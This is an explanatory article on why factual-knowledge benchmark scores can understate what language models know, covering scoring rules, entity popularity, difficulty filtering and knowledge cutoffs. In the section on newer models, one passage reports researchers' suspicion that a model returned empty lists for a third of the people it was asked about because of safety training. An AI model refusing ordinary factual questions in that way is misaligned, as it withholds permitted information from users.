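# Why language models can look less knowledgeable than they are: obscure entities, outdated answers and exact-match scoring

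## What a factual knowledge score measures

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. The model also picks up facts from that text. Researchers test this knowledge by asking factual questions, and they usually report the percentage the model answers correctly. That percentage depends on what the model has learned, but also on which questions the testers chose, which answers they recorded as right and how they compared the model's replies with those answers.

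### How a closed-book test works

A closed-book question is a factual question that the model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compared the model to a student taking an exam without notes. The procedure has changed little since. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of little-known facts, the model still receives only the question.

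Each question comes with a gold answer, which the benchmark records as correct. A scoring rule compares the model's reply with the gold answer, and the score is the share of questions for which the rule marks the reply correct. Typical questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) are where David Hibbett earned his bachelor's degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst) and how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017-18 season (25).

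Few people could answer either question, and both are about entities with low popularity. Popularity is how well known an entity is, and researchers estimate it from page views, database entries or mentions in training text. The long tail is the very large number of entities that are each rarely mentioned. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

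Exact match, the strictest common scoring rule, accepts a reply only if it is identical to a gold answer after light clean-up of case, punctuation and articles. Some benchmarks keep an accepted-answer list, which holds the gold answer, its aliases (other valid names for the same entity, such as "Tim Cook" for "Timothy Donald Cook") and any other variants that count. Alias matching is exact match against that list. Containment matching is looser and accepts a reply if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it. An LLM grader is a language model prompted to decide whether the reply agrees with the gold answer. All of these rules sometimes make mistakes, either wrongly rejecting a correct reply or wrongly accepting an incorrect one.

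### Where exact match came from

Exact-match scoring comes from reading tests, in which the model was given a passage containing the answer. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered each one. A model then had to select a piece of the same paragraph, called a span. For a question about what causes precipitation to fall, the answer was "gravity", copied from a passage that described rain falling "under gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues listed easy scoring as one of the benefits of this design.

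Comparing strings is reasonable when the person and the model both copy their answers from the same page, because the answers can differ only in which words they pick. Even then, people did not agree perfectly. Humans scored 86.8% on SQuAD by F1, which, unlike exact match, gives partial credit for shared words.

Exact-match scoring then spread to tests with no set passage. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) lists ten short-answer datasets from 2013 to 2019, six of which use it. As early as 2017, human testers on the trivia benchmark *Quasar* lost marks for typing "0" where the gold answer was "zero".

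A model that writes its own answer has no text to copy from, so it may word a correct answer differently from the benchmark. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers from T5, a Google model, that exact match had marked wrong. They found that 93 were wrong, 20 differed from the gold answer only in phrasing, 20 were valid answers that the benchmark had failed to list, and 17 answered questions that nobody could settle without a date or other context. Adjusting for these cases raised the model's score to 57.8%. Under exact match, their best models had scored about 35%.

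The model's style of reply can matter even more. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, on 301 questions. It scored 12.6% under exact match, but human judges marked 71.4% of the same replies correct. With 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt, the exact-match score rose to 33.9% and the human-judged score to 75.8%. Most of the exact-match gain therefore came from the model replying more in the benchmark's style.

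### "Who is the chief executive of Apple?"

One question shows most of the ways a knowledgeable model can lose a mark. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, found it in Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real Google searches. The question's only gold answer was "Timothy Donald Cook". Suppose the benchmark's makers have since added one alias, "Tim Cook", for the looser rules to use. The three string-matching rules would then treat some possible replies as follows.

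| Reply | Exact match | Alias matching | Containment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Donald Cook | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Tim Cook | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Apple's chief executive is Tim Cook. | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| John Ternus | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| John Ternus, who took over from Tim Cook | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| I am not sure who holds the post now. | rejects | rejects | rejects |

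Si and colleagues reported a case in which exact match rejected a correct alias. A model that extracted its answers from Wikipedia passages replied "Tim Cook", and exact match marked this wrong because the reference answer used another form of his name. Alias matching fixes this error only for names that someone has listed.

Exact match still rejects the full sentence, because the sentence as a whole is not on the list of accepted answers. Kamalloo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the gold answer is "1995" and the reply is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Containment matching accepts both sentences. It would also accept a sentence denying that Tim Cook runs Apple, since his name appears in it.

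The table includes two replies naming John Ternus because the correct answer has changed. Apple (2026) announced in April that Ternus would become chief executive on 1 September 2026 and that Cook, in the post since 2011, would become executive chairman. Xinhua's *John Ternus succeeds Tim Cook as Apple CEO* (2026) reported that the handover took effect that day and that Apple's leadership page now listed Ternus as chief executive. So in December 2026 the correct reply is "John Ternus", but a benchmark with the old gold answer rejects it under every rule in the table. The longer reply passes containment matching only because it also mentions Cook. Two of the rules still accept "Tim Cook", so an old model gets credit for an outdated answer.

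If the gold answer is updated to "John Ternus", a model with a knowledge cutoff in 2025 will reply "Tim Cook" and be marked wrong, although the reply was true when its training data ended. Giving an outdated answer is a different failing from never having learned who ran Apple. Roberts and colleagues met the same problem with a question about the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, where the gold answer was Karen Bradley and the model answered James Brokenshire. They classed the question as unanswerable because it gave no date.

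A refusal is harder to interpret. A model may know Cook's name and still decline to answer, perhaps because its developers trained it to be careful about positions whose holders change. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, the refusal counts as ignorance. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, added a third grade, "not attempted", in SimpleQA, the OpenAI benchmark from which Haas and colleagues made theirs. *Cortex* (2026) instructs its LLM grader to group refusals with replies too vague to make a factual claim, which would probably include "a senior Apple executive".

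Evaluators can calculate two rates from the three grades. If a model attempts 80 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right, its overall rate is 60%, and its rate among attempted questions is 75%. Haas and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, here about 67%. None of the three figures shows how many of the 20 refused questions the model could have answered correctly.

Finally, a model can lose the mark because it fails to recall a fact it has stored. A fact is stored if the model can reproduce it under favourable conditions, such as when given the text that originally preceded it, and recalled if the model also produces it when asked an ordinary question. A model might complete an encyclopedia article about Apple with Cook's name and still answer the plain question wrongly, though this is unlikely for so famous a company and much easier to imagine for a small regional one. A better scoring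 rule cannot fix this, because the model has not given a correct reply. The direction of the question can matter too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but cannot answer which band played its first gig there.

### Three meanings of "the model knows this"

Someone who says a model knows who runs Apple may mean that it stores the fact, that it answered one question correctly, or that it would answer correctly however the question was worded. Each of these claims needs its own test.

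For storage, Calderon and colleagues give the model a passage from Wikipedia, cut off just before the answer, and have it complete the statement. In a second version they keep the passage but replace its last sentence with a question. They take eight replies to each and calculate

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct replies to question q and i the number of incorrect ones. The model stores the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 in at least one of the two versions. Success under such heavy prompting is good evidence that the fact is in the model somewhere. It is poor evidence that a user would ever get it out.

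An ordinary benchmark asks each question in one wording, so it measures only whether the model answers that wording correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace this practice to earlier work that credited a model with a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". They point out that a model may complete that sentence with Berlin but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess, which a percentage-correct score can't distinguish from knowledge. Two of the philosophers whose definitions they review exclude lucky guesses from knowledge, Crispin Sartwell because a guess is not a belief and Robert Nozick because it has no justification.

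Calderon and colleagues reserve the word "knows" for the most demanding sense. They write four questions about each fact, two running from subject to object and two in reverse, and require g(q) to be above 0.5 on all four. This is stricter than the test for storage, which requires success on only one question out of two. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives a reason to expect a model to pass on some of these questions and fail on others. It traces the same fact to different parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) when the model performs different tasks, so success at one task is limited evidence of success at another.

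A model can also be somewhere between knowing and not knowing an answer. *KScope* (2025) classifies a model by whether it favours only the right answer, a few answers including the right one, a few wrong answers, a single wrong answer, or no answer in particular. A model with training text from before and after September 2026 could well favour both Cook and Ternus. If asked only once, it would look informed or ignorant depending on which name it gave.

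### From stored facts to the reported score

A simple identity connects what a model stores to the score that a benchmark reports:

**share marked correct = K·R·S + (1 − K·R)·F**

K is the share of the tested facts that the model stores, and R is the share of those stored facts that it recalls when asked. Their product, K·R, is the share of questions the model answers correctly. S is the share of correct replies that the scoring rule accepts, and F is the share of wrong replies, including refusals, that it accepts.

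In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with K = 0.95, R = 0.70, S = 0.80 and F = 0.02, the model stores 950 of the facts and recalls 665 of them, so 66.5% of its replies are correct. The scoring rule accepts 532 of the correct replies and about 7 of the 335 wrong ones, so it marks 539 replies, or about 54%, as correct. A reader who took the other 46% for missing knowledge would greatly overestimate it, because the model lacks only 5% of the facts. Recall failures lower the score by 28.5 percentage points and wrongly rejected replies lower it by another 13.3, while wrongly accepted replies raise it by 0.7.

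These numbers are illustrative, but the values of K and R are plausible for strong models, given that Calderon and colleagues found 95–98% of facts stored and 25–33% not recalled without extended reasoning. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model succeeded on all four questions, so R for a single question should be somewhat higher. The identity also holds only if a model never answers correctly about a fact it does not store. That is nearly true for questions with many possible answers but false for yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets about half right.

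Very different models can have the same score. With K = 0.60, R = 0.90, S = 0.98 and F = 0.02, the score is again about 54%, although this model lacks 40% of the facts. Distinguishing the two cases, or correcting a score by solving the identity for K, requires separate measurements of R, S and F.

A high F can also make a model look better than it is. If K and R stay at 0.95 and 0.70 but a lenient rule has S = 0.95 and F = 0.20, the score is about 70%, above the 66.5% of replies that are correct. The effect is larger for models that know less, because they give more wrong replies that the rule can accept. Under the same rule, a model that answers 20% of questions about obscure entities correctly would score 35% on them.

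Values of F this high have occurred in practice. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT to grade its own replies, it accepted at least 30 of the 86 that human judges had rejected, an F of about 0.35. Its score was 77.1%, compared with 71.4% under human grading. Many of the wrongly accepted replies were long and contained invented detail. GPT-4, grading the same replies, wrongly accepted only 9.

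## Choosing which entities to ask about

A test maker first decides which people, places and things to ask about. The share of facts a model stores and the share of those it recalls both vary by entity, so K and R in the scoring identity are averages over the entities in the test. If the test maker replaces famous rivers with minor ones, the same model scores lower.

### Ways of measuring popularity

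Most researchers estimate an entity's popularity from page views, which Wikipedia publishes for every article. Others count the facts, such as a date of birth or an employer, listed for the entity in Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. Counting how often the entity appears in the model's training data gives the closest measure of what the model had a chance to learn about it, but many developers keep that data private.

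The measures of popularity agree only loosely. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared three of them by correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Page views correlated at about 0.34 with how often an entity's name appeared in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. The number of recorded facts pointing to the entity correlated at 0.41 with the name count and at 0.26 with page views. With correlations this low, many entities that look obscure by one measure will look moderately or very popular by another.

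Agreement also depends on the subject and the language. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) compared page views on English and Chinese Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for car models but only 0.16 for natural disasters, so a disaster that few English speakers look up may be famous in China.

The dates of the page views used to measure popularity also matter. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted page views only up to December 2024, when the studied model's training data ended. It gives Greenland as an example of an entity whose popularity can jump after that date. Newer page views would make Greenland look better known than it was in the training data.

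Even with access to the training data, counting mentions of an entity is difficult. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the football team, and misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by labelling the entity mentions in English Wikipedia, including phrases such as "the team", and training twelve small models on the labelled text. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved through the labels were about the right entity. When they instead searched for every known alias and ignored capital letters, the figure fell as low as 27%. When they asked the models questions about entities of varying popularity, the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views did. Their largest model had only a billion parameters, so the result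 may not carry over fully to larger models.

Page views are a reasonable stand-in for familiarity when nothing better is available. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that 22 models assigned to entities' names, a rough sign of how familiar the names were. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are therefore good enough for sorting thousands of entities into broad bands, but not for estimating how well a model should know any one of them.

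Some test makers combine several counts. *KGHaluBench* (2026) merges page views, links, article length and number of statements into one estimate of an entity's popularity. It then adjusts the estimate for each type of entity by the scores that models achieved on that type. The adjustment makes the estimate better at predicting difficulty, but it also builds part of the link between popularity and accuracy into the estimate.

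Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) note in *TailNLG* that the field has no agreed definition of a long-tail, or obscure, entity. They set a separate cut-off for each category, based on the number of Wikidata statements, and count an entity as long-tail only if it also has a Wikipedia article in just one of English, Italian and Spanish. The same entity could be classed differently under another study's rule.

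### The studies that linked popularity to accuracy

Researchers could learn little from older question-answering benchmarks about how models perform on obscure subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that famous subjects dominated Natural Questions, and built a benchmark named PopQA to cover a wider range. They drew random facts from Wikidata, covering 16 types such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and used hand-written templates to turn them into questions. They also recorded each subject's monthly page views. They then asked ten models the resulting 14,000 questions and scored the replies by containment matching.

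GPT-3, the strongest model, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it answered 19% correctly, while two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model. Even the higher correlation leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained.

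Accuracy also depends partly on the type of fact. Models did well on questions about a subject's country or sport even when the subject was obscure, and Mallen and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing from the name. A model that has never read about a person called Giuseppe can still guess that he is from Italy. A test of obscure entities that relies on such questions will overstate what the model knows.

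Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted training documents instead of page views. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Doing this for 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the open model BLOOM-176B correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand.

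The counts were noisy. Of the 300 documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. But the counts were consistent across five collections of text, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A count from a public collection may therefore be a fair substitute when the model's own training data is secret.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting only the documents that mention the question's entity, or only those that mention the answer. Where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy. A fact can therefore be obscure even when its entity is popular. Dante is famous, but many facts about him are not, and a test built from page views would class them all as popular.

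Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared bands of popularity directly in *Head-to-Tail*. They ranked films, books, academic entities and general encyclopedia entries by votes or views, or by number of facts where no such data existed. They then divided each ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. Among film titles in IMDb, the head has 767, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million, or over 99.9% of the titles.

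The benchmark has about 18,000 questions, with equal numbers from each band. GPT-4, the best of 16 models, scored 40.3% on the head, 33.4% on the torso and 19.0% on the tail. The instructions invited the models to reply "unsure", and much of this decline came from GPT-4 answering fewer questions. It gave no answer to about 36% of head questions and 65% of tail questions. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time on the head and 54% on the tail.

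Popularity bands also can't be compared across subjects. GPT-4 scored 59.3% on popular film entities and 10.9% on obscure ones, but for books the figures were 22.8% and 16.9%. It did worse on the most popular academic entities (15.8%) than on obscure books.

### From correlation to cause

These correlations do not prove that models fail on obscure entities because they have read little about them. Questions about obscure entities might be harder to understand, or their gold answers might be wrong more often. The scoring rule is a less likely explanation, at least on its own, because three studies found the same decline using different rules. Mallen and colleagues used containment matching, Kandpal and colleagues used exact match, and Sun and colleagues used an LLM grader.

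Kandpal and colleagues tested the first explanation using human answers. They took questions that five annotators had answered using the relevant Wikipedia text, and compared each annotator's answers with those of the other four. Agreement was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, where models do worst. So the obscure questions were at least clear enough for someone with the source to answer.

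They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both a question's entity and its answer, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on the remaining documents and asked both models the same questions.

The second model did much worse on questions that had many supporting documents before the deletion. The wording, gold answers and scoring rule were the same for both models, so they can't explain the drop. The second model had also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly weaker overall, which probably explains a small part of the drop. On questions that had few supporting documents, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference. The experiment is strong evidence that models know well-covered facts because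 they saw them repeatedly in training. It is natural to infer that models lack obscure facts because they saw them too rarely, but the deletion couldn't test this because the first model knew too few of those facts.

In any particular test, some of the gap can still be an artefact, because it is harder to write good questions about obscure entities. One reason is that different entities can share a name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 names that are not unique among its river articles. One question in *Head-to-Tail* asks who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The gold answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The question gave the year, so this was GPT-4's error, but without the year the question would have been ambiguous.

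Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured how common such defects are. An audit of draft questions about obscure entities from Wikidata found that about 12% used a name that could refer to more than one thing. Among candidate questions covering a wider range of facts, 33% to 46% of the most obscure failed a check against the web. Li added an identifying detail to the questions, such as a country or year, and later removed another 89 of 1,400. Removing them changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so careful screening can keep the problem small, but without it a test maker could mistake many bad questions for ignorance in the model.

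### The gap in newer models

Later models know far more, but the gap persists. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about an entity instead of answering fixed questions. Their benchmark, BeQu, has 10,000 entities drawn at random from English Wikipedia. They compared each model's statements with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages to measure recall (the share of those facts that the statements covered) and precision (the share of statements that the sources supported). For their RiDiC benchmark, Braslavski and colleagues asked for longer texts about 3,000 rivers, disasters and car models and checked each claim against the entity's Wikipedia article.

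| Study and model | What it measured | Popular | Middling | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 | Questions answered correctly | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| Giordano and Razniewski, GPT-5.4 | Recall | 38.7% | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Giordano and Razniewski, GPT-5.4 | Precision | 79.2% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 | Supported claims, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
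| Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 | Supported claims, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 | Supported claims, car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |

The two newer studies seem to disagree about whether models make more mistakes on obscure entities. GPT-5.4's precision was almost the same for obscure entities as for famous ones, while the share of GPT-5's claims supported by Wikipedia fell by 14 to 25 points. The results probably differ because of how much the models had to write. GPT-5 made nearly as many claims about obscure rivers as about famous ones, an average of 27 against 30. BeQu's prompt lets the model give a short list, or an empty one if it does not know the entity. A model that can leave things out covers less but stays fairly accurate, much as GPT-4 did when it could reply "unsure".

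The BeQu prompt includes a hint to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that follows this hint will list fewer facts about an obscure entity even if it knows more, so the prompt may also account for some of the fall in recall from 38.7% to 24.2%.

The size of the RiDiC gap depends on which Wikipedia pages are used as evidence. When the researchers added other pages to the check, the gap between popular and obscure rivers shrank from 24 points to 13, and the other two gaps shrank by a similar proportion. This was mostly because popular entities scored lower, which suggests that the extra pages caused the checker to make mistakes. Popular entities still scored higher than obscure ones in every case, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

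The effect of popularity varies by model. DeepSeek V3.2 had higher precision and recall on popular entities than on the rest, while Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed between 6% and 8% in all three popularity bands. The kind of entity can matter more than its popularity. In a separate comparison of ten subject areas, GPT-5.4's recall was 39.6% for events and 13.5% for people. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it reluctant to discuss them. It would probably score much lower on a test mostly about people than on one mostly about events.

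### One model, three averages

Suppose a model answers 85% of questions about popular entities correctly, 60% about middling ones and 30% about obscure ones. Its overall score is the average of the three, weighted by the share of questions in each band:

**overall score = w₁ × 85 + w₂ × 60 + w₃ × 30**

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, and the test maker chooses them, often without saying so. The table shows the results of three choices of weights for this model, A, and for a second hypothetical model, B, which is slightly weaker on popular entities and stronger on the others.

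| Mix of popular, middling and obscure | Model A (85, 60, 30) | Model B (80, 65, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 58% | 62% |
| 5%, 33%, 62% (BeQu's entities) | 43% | 50% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% (an invented usage mix) | 79% | 76% |

Model A's score ranges from 43% to 79% with no change in what it knows, and the two models swap places in the last row. The second row's weights are the proportions of BeQu's 10,000 entities that have at least 50 Wikidata statements, 20 to 49, and fewer than 20. This row suits someone who wants to know how much of an encyclopedia the model has learned. The third row suits someone who wants to know how often users get a right answer, but its weights are made up because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the companies that run the major models and search engines do not publish their query logs.

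When a test draws a third of its questions from each of three popularity bands, the meaning of the average score depends on how the test maker defined the bands. *Head-to-Tail* gives each band a third of the total popularity, so an equal mix comes fairly close to weighting entities by the attention they get. GPT-4 averaged 41.7% on its film questions with this mix. Weighting the bands by the number of IMDb titles or people in each would give between 11% and 12%, because nearly all of them are in the tail, the least popular band.

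Eligibility rules can skew even a random sample of entities. Giordano and Razniewski required an article of at least 2,000 characters and ten Wikidata statements, and excluded entities that a language model classified as uninformative or ambiguous. Braslavski and colleagues found about 426,000 rivers in Wikidata, of which about 41,000 had an English Wikipedia article and fewer than 18,000 had one that editors did not consider a stub. These filters are sensible because nobody can check a claim without a source. But they leave only the better-documented obscure entities, so the scores probably overstate how much models know about obscure entities in general.

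### Keeping only the hard questions

Test makers often want questions that current models fail, because a test on which every model scores 95% cannot rank them. For example, Haas and colleagues filtered questions by difficulty when they made SimpleQA Verified. Such filtering lowers every score by design, so the scores no longer estimate how much a model knows of any natural set of facts.

Keeping only the questions that one model failed can make two equally knowledgeable models score very differently. Imagine 1,000 questions and two models that each answer 600 correctly, including 480 that both get right. If the test maker keeps only the 400 that the first model failed, the first model scores zero, while the second answers 120 correctly and scores 30%. In practice, the first model would usually score somewhat above zero on a second try, because some of its failures were bad luck.

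This kind of filter also raises the share of defective questions. If 30 of the original 1,000 questions have a wrong gold answer, the scorer rejects every correct reply to them, so all 30 will be among the 400 that remain. Their share rises from 3% to 7.5%, and the highest score a perfectly informed model could reach falls from 97% to 92.5%.

Li shows how strong the effect can be with real models. The benchmark sorts questions into seven tiers of obscurity according to which of six reference models can answer them. A question enters the sixth tier if Gemini 3.1 Pro gets it right and Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, gets it wrong. Gemini 3 models score up to 94% on that tier, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.5. Li considers the Gemini scores inflated by this selection rule and leaves the family out of the comparison of leading models. The rule also puts Kimi K2.5 at a disadvantage,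 because the tier contains only questions it got wrong.

GPT-5.5 averages 82.6% over all seven tiers. The seventh tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed too, and the best models answer roughly 22–28% of them correctly. Quoting only the seventh-tier score would make leading models look ignorant of most facts.

If a language model chooses the entities, the test leans towards famous ones and gives scores that are too high, because the model can only write questions from facts it has learned. When Li had GPT-5 write questions at several levels of difficulty, about 82% of them fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever the prompt asked for.

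Low scores on obscure entities still matter. The retraining experiment shows that what a model has read affects what it can answer, and a wrong answer about a minor river is a real failure for the person who asked. In many cases the model may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found, but that doesn't make the answer more useful. Tests made of famous entities hide these failures, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that common evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare knowledge. A score of 30% on obscure entities and one of 85% on popular ones can both be accurate, but neither is the share of all facts that the model knows.

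### What to decide and what to report

Separate scores for each band are the most useful thing a test maker can publish, because readers can then apply their own weights. Each band needs enough questions to make its score reliable. At a score of 30%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way with 200 questions and about 13 with 50. Test makers also need to explain their other decisions in a line or two.

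| Decision | What to report |
|---|---|
| Which entities are eligible | The source list and every filter, such as a minimum article length, with the number of entities each filter removed |
| How to measure popularity | The count, its language and its dates, and whether it covers the entity alone or the entity together with the answer |
| Where to divide the bands | The cut-offs and how many eligible entities fall in each band |
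| How to combine the bands | The weights and the population or usage they represent, or no overall score if there is no good reason for any weights |
| Which types of entity and fact to include | Scores by type, refusal rates, and how often a guess from the name alone would succeed |
| How to handle shared names | The identifying detail in each question and the number of ambiguous questions that remain |
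| Whether to filter by difficulty | The models and versions behind the filter, their scores listed separately, and scores on a random sample of the unfiltered questions |

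## Dating the questions and their answers

Many facts about an entity change over time, so after choosing the entities, a test maker must also decide the date on which the answers should be correct. The question about Apple's chief executive shows two ways to get this wrong.

A gold answer can be older than the model's knowledge, as when a benchmark still lists Tim Cook. This lowers S in the scoring identity, because the scorer rejects a correct reply, and raises F, because the scorer accepts an outdated one.

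A gold answer can also be newer than the model's cutoff. For example, the benchmark may list John Ternus when the model's training data ended in 2025. This lowers K no matter how well the model learned its training data.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts wrong answers about office-holders in a similar way. It separates answers that were correct at the model's cutoff from those that name someone who had already left office by then, an error the cutoff does not explain. To tell the two apart, a tester has to know the model's cutoff, and the developer's published date is only a rough guide.

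### Stated and effective cutoffs

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared models' stated cutoffs with the dates of the text the models predict best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured each model's perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts a text. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

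The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023, mostly copies that web crawls had picked up from other sites. The filters meant to remove duplicates had missed many of them because they did not treat copies as identical if they differed only in spacing or footnote numbers. Pythia's effective cutoff matched the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020, because its training data contained that copy three times, which outweighed the older versions.

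The same lag appears in answers to questions. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, wrote 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019. The researchers then trained it further on the 2022 answers to other questions that it could already sometimes get right. Its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62% in relative terms, even on questions that gave no date, so much of the newer knowledge was already in the model.

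An effective cutoff in this sense is the date that a model's answers tend to match, and the model may still contain a good deal of information about later years. Other researchers have looked for the date at which a model's knowledge runs out, by asking about events in order and finding where accuracy falls. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial news and markets from January 2023 to September 2026. The first two rows below come from *LLMLagBench* and the rest from *FinCutBench*.

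| Model | Stated cutoff | What the dated questions showed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Accuracy drops in September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Accuracy drops in February 2023, then almost to zero in December 2024 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | Accuracy reaches its low level in March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Accuracy declines from October 2025 and reaches its low level in June 2026 |
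| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Accuracy reaches its low level in June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | Accuracy reaches its low level in June 2026 |

Stated cutoffs can be too late or too early. GPT-OSS-120B knew much less about the last ten months before its stated cutoff, while GPT-6 Astra still scored above its low level on questions about May 2026, after its stated cutoff. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, because its estimated cutoff moved between March and June when Li and colleagues resampled the questions.

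Claude Haiku 5.5 matches its stated cutoff exactly, but its accuracy had been falling for months before that date. A question about February 2026 would therefore be an unfair test, even though it falls within the official cutoff. The date also depends on the subject, as Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements and in August on economic and policy news. A developer's stated date can also have more than one meaning. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data.

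Some of the measured drops may come from the questions. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop, like Claude Sonnet 4's in February 2023, marks the end of one phase of training. But their results show a drop in that same month for models from nine developers, and it is unlikely that all nine ended a training phase together. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web may hold less text about later events. Li and colleagues checked for changes in difficulty by giving the same questions to older models that could not have known any of the answers. Accuracy fell clearly more for the five newer models in this comparison than for the older ones.

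Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace these measurements, because the answer can be wrong. Pęzik and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B and got September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI states.

### Models that know the new answer and give the old one

A model can give an outdated answer because it never learned the new one, or because the plain question leads it to recall the old one first. The second case is a failure of recall rather than missing knowledge, so it lowers R in the scoring identity.

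In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind in four small open models. For 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or football coach, they compared the probabilities each model gave the old and new names. With a plain question, the old name got the higher probability in 53–54% of cases. The researchers then excluded changes where a model gave the new name too low a probability even when the question included a date. In 4–10% of the rest, the old name was more probable until the question included a date. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the new name in 61–81% of those cases. By this measure, in most cases where these small models gave an outdated answer, they had not also learned the newer one.

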